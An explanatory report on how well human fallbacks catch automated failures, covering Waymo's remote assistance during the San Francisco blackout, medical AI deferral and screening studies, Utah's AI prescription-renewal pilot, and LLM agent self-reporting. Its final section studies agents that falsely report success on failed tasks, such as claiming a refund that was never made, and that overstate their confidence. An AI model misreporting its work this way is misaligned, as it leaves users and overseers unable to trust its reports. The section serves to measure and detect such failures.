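On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. The assistants give guidance but do not drive the cars.

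This worked for several hours. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that it had no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, quotes a Waymo statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

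In most cases, the cars therefore seem to have recognised the dark signals and asked for help when they were unsure. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. Some of the requests may have been unnecessary, and these take up an assistant's time just as necessary ones do. Waymo notes that nobody can be certain, without an expert review of each stop, whether the car needed the help it received.

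Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls to it by emergency dispatchers. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one of them took 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually.

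The effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage, and the city concedes that its records were not designed to measure the cars' contribution. The stops still raise a question about SAE levels. Smith argues that a car may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help where a human driver would not.

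Tesla said its ride-hailing cars in the area, which had human drivers, completed all their rides that day. A human driver may be slow or inattentive but serves only one car, so requests from other cars cannot keep the driver busy. Remote assistants are cheaper because many cars share them, but sharing works only if the cars need help at different times.

### Why the average load is misleading

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. The following example uses a similar ratio, but its other numbers are invented.

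Suppose that 20 assistants serve 800 cars, that each car asks for help once every two hours, and that each request takes one minute. The cars make 400 requests an hour, and the assistants could handle 1,200. If the requests arrive independently, about seven assistants are busy on average, and all 20 are busy only about 0.002% of the time. A manager might conclude from these figures that the service has too many staff.

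Now the power fails and all 800 cars request help in the same minute. The assistants answer 20 requests per minute, so the average car waits about 20 minutes and the last one about 40. If a car needs an answer within two minutes to avoid blocking traffic, only 40 of the 800 get one in time, and h, the share of requests that reach the fallback in time, drops to 5%.

One such power cut barely changes the annual average of h. At 400 requests an hour, the fleet makes about 3.5 million a year. The power cut adds 800, or 0.02%, and even if 760 of these get a late answer, h still averages about 99.98% for the year. Anyone who put that average into the reliability formula would predict almost no blocked streets, because using the average assumes that the late answers are spread across the year and the city.

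Answering all 800 requests within two minutes would take 400 assistants, twenty times as many. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than employing that many people. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. If this allowed 90% of the cars in the example to proceed without sending a request, the 20 assistants could answer the other 80 in four minutes.

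Assistants also no longer check the decisions of cars that have stopped requesting help. If the assistants had been correcting one decision in every 200, three or four of the 720 cars that now proceed by themselves would make a mistake that an assistant would have prevented.

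## Medical AI that sends uncertain cases to clinicians

A hospital can use clinicians much as Waymo uses remote assistants, who help only when a car requests it. A diagnostic model handles the scans it classifies with high confidence, and clinicians read the rest. This is attractive partly because there are too few readers. British breast screening requires two people to read every mammogram, but the country has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

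Medical AI can divide work with clinicians in two ways. A deferral system lets the model decide every case in which it is confident, whether or not it finds disease, and refers the rest to a clinician. A clearing system lets the model decide only that a scan is normal, and clinicians read all the others. Because the model in a clearing system never diagnoses disease by itself, its only errors that no clinician reviews are cases of missed disease. These are also the hardest errors to discover later, because a patient with a normal result usually has no further tests.

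### How a deferral rule learns when to defer

The simplest deferral rule is selective prediction, which refers a case to a clinician when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. But this rule doesn't account for how well the clinician would do. If clinicians make even more errors than the model on a certain kind of scan, referring those scans to them makes the results worse.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns from past cases whether to rely on the model or the clinician. It never looks at the images. For each past case it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and the truth as established by a biopsy or later follow-up. The method has four steps:

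1. Arrange the past cases by the model's score.
2. For each range of scores, compare how often the model and the clinicians were right.
3. Assign each range to whichever did better.
4. Test the resulting rule on cases that played no part in setting it.

When a new patient arrives, the model produces a score, which the rule uses to determine whether the model or a clinician should decide. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 past cases.

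| Model's score for disease | Cases | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 6,000 | 12 | 30 | Model |
| Fairly low | 2,500 | 150 | 75 | Clinicians |
| Fairly high | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | Clinicians |
| Near 1 | 500 | 15 | 40 | Model |

The model alone would make 377 errors and the clinicians alone 235. Together they make 192, and the clinicians read only 35% of the cases. A rule used in practice would weight missed disease and false alarms differently.

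This method avoids one of the mistakes in the simple multiplication, that of using the fallback's average success rate. The clinicians are wrong in 2.4% of all cases but in 4.7% of the cases that the rule refers to them, and the rule uses the second figure. It can't prevent the 27 errors in the cases that the model keeps, and referring all of those cases to the clinicians would result in 70 errors instead.

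*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, an earlier account of the work, reports that the deferral system, CoDoC, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading on a large set of British mammograms and missed no more cancers. It also cut the need for clinicians to read images by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial X-ray systems, but no deferral rule could have significantly improved the other two. Deferral works only if the model's scores separate the cases where the model does better from those where the clinician does.

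All these tests used stored records. The clinicians had given their opinions during ordinary work, when they read every case. Under a deferral system, they would read only the uncertain cases, where disease would be much more common, and they would know that the model was uncertain about them. The records can't show whether clinicians would read those cases as well under these conditions as they did in ordinary work.

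*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the same idea to liver scarring, reducing the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, the kind of difference that makes deferral worthwhile.

A system's thresholds may need to change when it moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's mammography model at 12 British sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the model's threshold. A deferral rule consists of such thresholds, so a hospital would have to check the rule against local cases before relying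 on it.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI in everyday use among 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme. The study compared ordinary double reading with double reading in which at least one of the two radiologists used AI software. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

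The software tags the examinations that look least suspicious, 57% of the total, as "normal". It also selects the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist first reads these images without help. If the radiologist judges them unsuspicious, the software displays a warning, marks the suspicious region, and prompts the radiologist to look again.

When the software tags a case "normal", the radiologist is a fallback, since a careful reading can catch a cancer the software missed. With the safety net, the software checks the radiologist's reading instead.

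Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. They saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every eleven warnings. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings they rejected had correctly flagged a cancer.

The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists found only 20 cancers among them, so the tag appears safe. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had not read any of the tagged examinations, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

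However, those 20 cancers are only the ones found by radiologists who could see the tag. The software also processed the control group's images but hid the results from radiologists. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that would have carried the tag, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations.

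Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, so the tag may have made them less thorough. But with so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists who saw the tag also referred just as large a share of these examinations for discussion with colleagues as those who did not.

Neither figure includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Women who are not recalled don't have a biopsy, so their results count as correct until a tumour appears. The German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. At that rate, roughly 1,200 cancers would appear later, in addition to the 2,881 that PRAIM found. The software tagged 45 of the 2,881 as normal. If it had also tagged a quarter of the other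 1,200 as normal, it would have missed about 345. Many of those tumours may have been invisible or absent at screening, so not all would be reading errors. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

The comparison between the groups has another weakness. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could see the tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the software and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The larger difference comes from a statistical adjustment, which held up well in the researchers' checks but is weaker evidence than random assignment.

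### MASAI and the cancers found between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read high-risk ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading with AI.

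The trial then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This count can include tumours that the software and every radiologist missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported reading met that standard. The result doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

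The trial also reported a higher sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detects:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, compared with 74% without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening. If all of those would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would also have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.21, and the largest fall in the range given by The ASCO Post is 0.70. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have been found only later, perhaps at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

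Interval cancers are an imperfect count of missed disease. Some tumours grow quickly and were not visible at the screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 2025). The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. If the same share applied to MASAI's AI group, about 0.5 of its 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 would have been visible. The count also leaves out slow-growing tumours missed at one screening and found at the next.

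A study is much less informative if it ignores interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography research, examined six studies that reported the AI's error rates or accuracy. Two of them counted only the cancers that screening had found. Such a study counts a patient as healthy if both the radiologists and the AI missed a cancer, so it doesn't record their shared failure.

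MASAI measured the failure rate of the AI and radiologists working together, so nobody had to estimate it by multiplying separate rates. This required a trial with more than 100,000 women and a two-year wait. The result applies to one national programme and one AI system. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if the software cleared women by itself.

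### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested one such system on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Chest radiologists re-read the images, including those the software would have cleared, to establish the correct answers.

The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a detection rate of 99.1%. Its confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have cleared 130 patients. Ten of them, or about one in 13, had an abnormal X-ray, and one of those abnormalities was critical. The share of abnormal X-rays among cleared patients is high despite the detection rate because 72% of all the patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a healthier population, the same software would clear far more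 normal X-rays for each abnormal one.

Having experts re-read every image exposes errors made by both the software and the hospitals' own radiologists, whose original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays. PRAIM could not detect such shared errors before its follow-up. But re-reading can't reveal disease that doesn't show on an X-ray, or mistakes that the experts also make. And because the test used old images, it could not show whether any patient would have been harmed.

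### When the clinician has seen the AI's answer

An AI and a radiologist may both misread a scan because it is hard, even if the radiologist doesn't know what the AI concluded. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first, the AI's error can also cause the radiologist's.

Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi studied this effect in older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and found that wrong prompts changed readers' decisions. In one analysis, they re-examined data from 50 readers who had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the marks. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised the chance of catching a relatively easy cancer by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered the chance of catching a difficult one by 14.5 points. The software had marked most of the easy cancers, so a skilled reader may have taken the absence of a mark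 as reassurance. An average over all readers and cases would have hidden this loss.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. These results show that experience gives only partial protection, but they don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the AI was fictitious and was wrong far more often than a real product would be.

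When the AI overlooks a cancer, it gives no prompt, so the reader has no suggestion to disagree with. Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study of this situation, in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts.

This difference changes the result of the reliability formula. Suppose an AI misses 100 cancers. A developer who tests the radiologists without AI would expect them to miss 29 of these. Working with the AI, they would miss 61, more than twice as many. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, which may have affected how the radiologists behaved. Whatever the true size of the effect, a developer can't assume that clinicians who have seen the AI's answer will succeed as often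 as they do without it.

Hiding the AI's answer is not always better. The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's prompts and found more cancers overall. Prompts can help readers find the many cancers that the AI catches but make them more likely to overlook the few that it misses. That would raise the total number found but worsen fallback coverage.

Some designs keep part of the AI's benefit without showing clinicians its answer first. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a group discussion, even if the radiologists had found nothing. PRAIM's safety net also activates only after the radiologist has made a judgement, but its "normal" tag is visible beforehand. In a deferral system, the clinician could read the case without seeing the AI's score, but would still know from the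 referral that the AI was unsure.

Warning clinicians about the problem may not be enough. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training might still have reduced the effect. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second human reader who sees the first reader's opinion may therefore be a weaker check than one who does not see it.

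Clinicians could also lose skill, which would weaken the fallback even when they read blind. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who checked patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the patients could also explain the drop, since the study only compared two periods.

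### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI questions the patient, checks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and either recommends a renewal or refers the request to a physician. For now, in the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

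Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the state's published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians agreed with 69% of the referrals that the AI made for clinical reasons and called 31% overly cautious.

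The next table converts these percentages into counts, on the assumption that all the referrals were clinical.

| For every 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the request, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the request, physician calls it overly cautious | 87 |

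If a renewal counts as an error only when both physicians withheld approval, 215 requests needed a physician's attention and the AI referred 193 of them, a detection rate of 90%. The rate is 75% if the first physician's doubts alone count as an error. Doctronic had previously said its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026).

The 97% figure is probably too high. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

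A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The state's memorandum lists what a pharmacy's dispensing record can leave out: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy, or another doctor's decision to stop the drug. If a patient's kidneys are failing without their knowledge, the AI and the reviewer may both approve a drug that has become dangerous, and their agreement would reflect a common-cause failure. The memorandum argues that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no better information, and that the list of permitted drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records.

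The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements analysed by then ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Incident reports depend on someone connecting an injury with a renewal, which is hard when the patient has taken the drug for years.

### What regulators ask for

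A regulator who wants to know the detection rate needs data on both the cases the AI referred and the cases it kept, but clinicians mostly see the referred cases. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of dangerous infections before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could notice the false alerts one by one, but they had no list of the patients for whom no alert had sounded.

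For an AI that works without a clinician, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used targets for both missed disease and false alarms. The developers of a system that detects diabetic eye disease had to test it on 900 people with diabetes to show that it met these targets. The system detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A hospital that uses the system knows from this trial that it may miss about one in eight patients with the disease, and that no specialist will review those patients' images at the time.

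The FDA has taken a different approach to Utah's pilot. State and federal laws don't allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Oversight therefore comes mainly from the state, which receives monthly reports from Doctronic, including analyses of cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed.

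Utah's memorandum also proposes rules that would require a referral however confident the AI is. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a stroke, new medicines and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The questions catch only problems that patients notice and mention, but the visits and tests can reveal ones they don't know about. The memorandum would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot.

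Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. In a letter to the board (ACP), the American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, and asks for harm to patients to be reported.

The most important change will come when physicians stop reviewing every renewal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Even if reviewers found no errors among 250 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. In the second phase, Fierce Healthcare reports, Doctronic will check a sample of 10% of cases. If 3% of renewals are inappropriate, as the five-month figures suggest, there would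 be 300 inappropriate renewals in every 10,000, and the sample would include about 30 of them. The sample could still provide a good estimate of the error rate, but it would no longer be much of a safeguard, because the other 270 would reach patients without any physician having looked at them.

By October, Utah had expanded the experiment to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's error rates can't be assumed to apply to the new companies' systems, which may fail on different patients and refer different cases.

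## Whether LLM agents report that they have failed

Developers often plan for an LLM agent to complete most tasks itself and pass the rest to a person, as Doctronic's AI does in Utah. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives agents a command for abstaining when they have low confidence or conflicting evidence. The agent gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, and a coordinating program then refers the case to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes escalation from the agent to a supervising agent and then to a human as the usual pattern for high-stakes systems. Other designs let the agent retry before escalating.

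Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, and staff can do nearly all of the other 20%. In these designs, a person or a retry takes over only when the agent signals a failure, so the agent and staff together succeed nearly every time only if the agent rarely fails without signaling it. The detection rate d is the share of failed tasks on which the agent reports that it failed or asks for help.

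### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents produce false successes, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no such refund.

Some of the data came from AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks involving apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Test programs check separately whether the apps are in the right state. Advani used published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, each with two agent designs. In 1,879 runs, the agent failed the task and wrote a status, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the status was "success".

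Now suppose that an agent fails 20% of its tasks and reports 75.8% of those failures as successes. In 1,000 tasks it fails 200 times, and about 152 of those failures look like successes. The other 48 go to a person, who corrects every one:

success rate = 80% + 20% × (1 − 0.758) ≈ 85%

A perfect human fallback therefore raises the success rate from 80% to about 85%, not to 100%.

The 75.8% figure depends on which runs Advani counted. It leaves out two other agent designs that never wrote "fail" and so never revealed a failure through their status. It also leaves out runs that ended without any status, which an operator could treat as a sign of failure. The two designs Advani kept had 1,042 such runs. If all were failures and someone noticed every one, d would be about 51% instead of 24%, and the perfect fallback would raise the success rate to about 90%.

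The AppWorld models date from 2024 or earlier. Advani also studied eight newer models on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Judged by the wording of the agent's last message, 36% of these failures were false successes, 44% were honest (the agent admitted the problem or handed the task over), and the rest were unclear. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

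The next table applies several of these rates to an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, assuming someone notices every failure the agent does not report as a success.

| Agents | Share of failures reported as success | Success rate with a perfect fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, customer service | 13% | 97% |
| All eight models, customer service | 36% | 93% |
| Four older models, AppWorld | 76% | 85% |
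| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, customer service | 79% | 84% |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it still reported success when it had failed. Advani read the reasoning in those cases and found that the model argued that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success also occurs on easy tasks. On AppWorld, it made up 88% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes one way a simple task can fail silently. In 900 records of runs by three models, agents sometimes replaced something they could not find with a plausible substitute, then continued as if nothing were missing.

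### Catching false claims afterwards

If the agent's own report is unreliable, another language model can read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five sets of instructions. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

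The best judge scored 0.64 on the customer-service runs. Giving judges the full task specification, with the actions the agent should have taken, did not help. The judges seemed to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished, and they rated false successes as more complete than honest failures.

A much simpler program did better by counting words and pairs of words in the record and learning which ones tend to accompany false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If people have time to check 10% of runs, the runs the program selects include 72% of the false successes, while those the best judge selects include 13%. About half of the program's alarms are false.

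At these rates, using the program on all the customer-service runs would lead to about 880 extra checks, which would find roughly 440 of the 616 false successes. If someone also noticed all the other failures, d would rise from 64% to 90%. However, the program depends on the vocabulary of the subject it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.67. A simpler version's score recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject, so a company would need to collect some of its own failures first.

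A similar program scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but that score is weak evidence about d. It measures how well the program separated false successes from failures the agent had admitted. The agent's status already separates those, but an operator needs to separate false successes from real ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

A developer can ask the agent for its probability of success instead of a yes-or-no report, and send tasks that fall below some threshold to a person. These estimates are well calibrated if they match the actual success rate, as in Burton's test for confidence scores. AUROC measures a separate property, discrimination, which is how reliably failures get lower estimates than successes.

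Suppose that three agents each complete 80 tasks out of 100, and that staff have time to check the 20 with the lowest confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Failures among the 20 tasks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every task | No | 0.5 | About 4, by chance |
| 80% on every task | Yes | 0.5 | About 4, by chance |
| 99% on successes, 90% on failures | No | 1 | 20 |

Correcting the first agent's overconfidence makes it the same as the second agent, but staff still find only four failures. The third agent is also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97%, but staff can use its estimates to identify every failure.

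Lowering all the estimates can raise d by pushing more tasks below a fixed threshold, but this also refers more tasks that the agent got right. For a given number of referrals, d rises only if discrimination improves.

Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses an agent that hands a task to a stronger model when its own estimated chance of success is low enough to justify the cost, and shows that the gain from this rule depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. An agent that overestimates its chances would hand over too few tasks, even if it ranked them perfectly by how likely it was to succeed.

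### Predictions before and during a task

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except in the Claude family, which seemed to be getting less overconfident and better at ranking the tasks.

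In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. It could decline an offer, or accept it and gain $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The model could see how its earlier attempts had turned out.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose even though its discrimination had not improved. It could already rank the tasks somewhat better than chance at the start, but this was of little use while it accepted nearly all of them. An agent that refers too few tasks to people might improve in the same way, up to the limit set by its discrimination.

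Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. Ten models estimated their chance of success again after every tool call. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

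Self-reported confidence may not drive a model's behaviour, but in the work-offer experiment the models' stated estimates strongly predicted which offers they accepted. Their choices were roughly sensible given those estimates, and were poor mainly because the estimates were too high.

### Predictions after the work is done

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance that the repair was successful. This copy could read the files but not run the code. In an ordinary review, it judged whether the finished repair was correct. In a second version, it had instructions to look for bugs first.

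| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted, bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work started | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, Gemini overestimated its success rate by 55 percentage points, the largest gap of the three models. Before starting work, it had predicted 99% success on average, a gap of 77 points. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after an ordinary review of it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but seeing the finished repair clearly did not help the models much in telling the two apart. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking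 repair reassures the reviewer.

AUROC values this low mean that confidence scores detect failures poorly. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, staff check the 20% with the lowest confidence, and the confidence scores follow bell curves. Then d, the share of failures caught, is about 27% at an AUROC of 0.58 and about 33% at 0.64. Checking 20% of tasks at random would catch 20% of failures.

A drop in confidence during the work does not identify failing tasks either. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed. Requesting help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted tasks mostly at random, or interrupted successful ones slightly more often.

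### Prompts and rewards that improve the estimates

In one repair task, the agent added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library website fetches. The repair failed, though the ordinary reviewer had given it a score of 85%. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results.

After an ordinary review, 72% of failed repairs had an estimate of at least 70%, compared with 45% after a bug search. With a threshold of 70%, d would therefore rise from 28% to 55%. But the bug search also lowered the estimates for correct repairs, so some of this gain comes with more false alarms.

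To separate better calibration from better discrimination, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt improved calibration without improving discrimination. Rescaling the ordinary estimates gave better calibration than the prompt did. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on good repairs and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that the search found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. A bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary estimate.

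Training could reward honest estimates directly. Kaddour and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2025), who added a reward for calibration to reinforcement learning. A standard way to score an estimate q is the squared penalty (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, then:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

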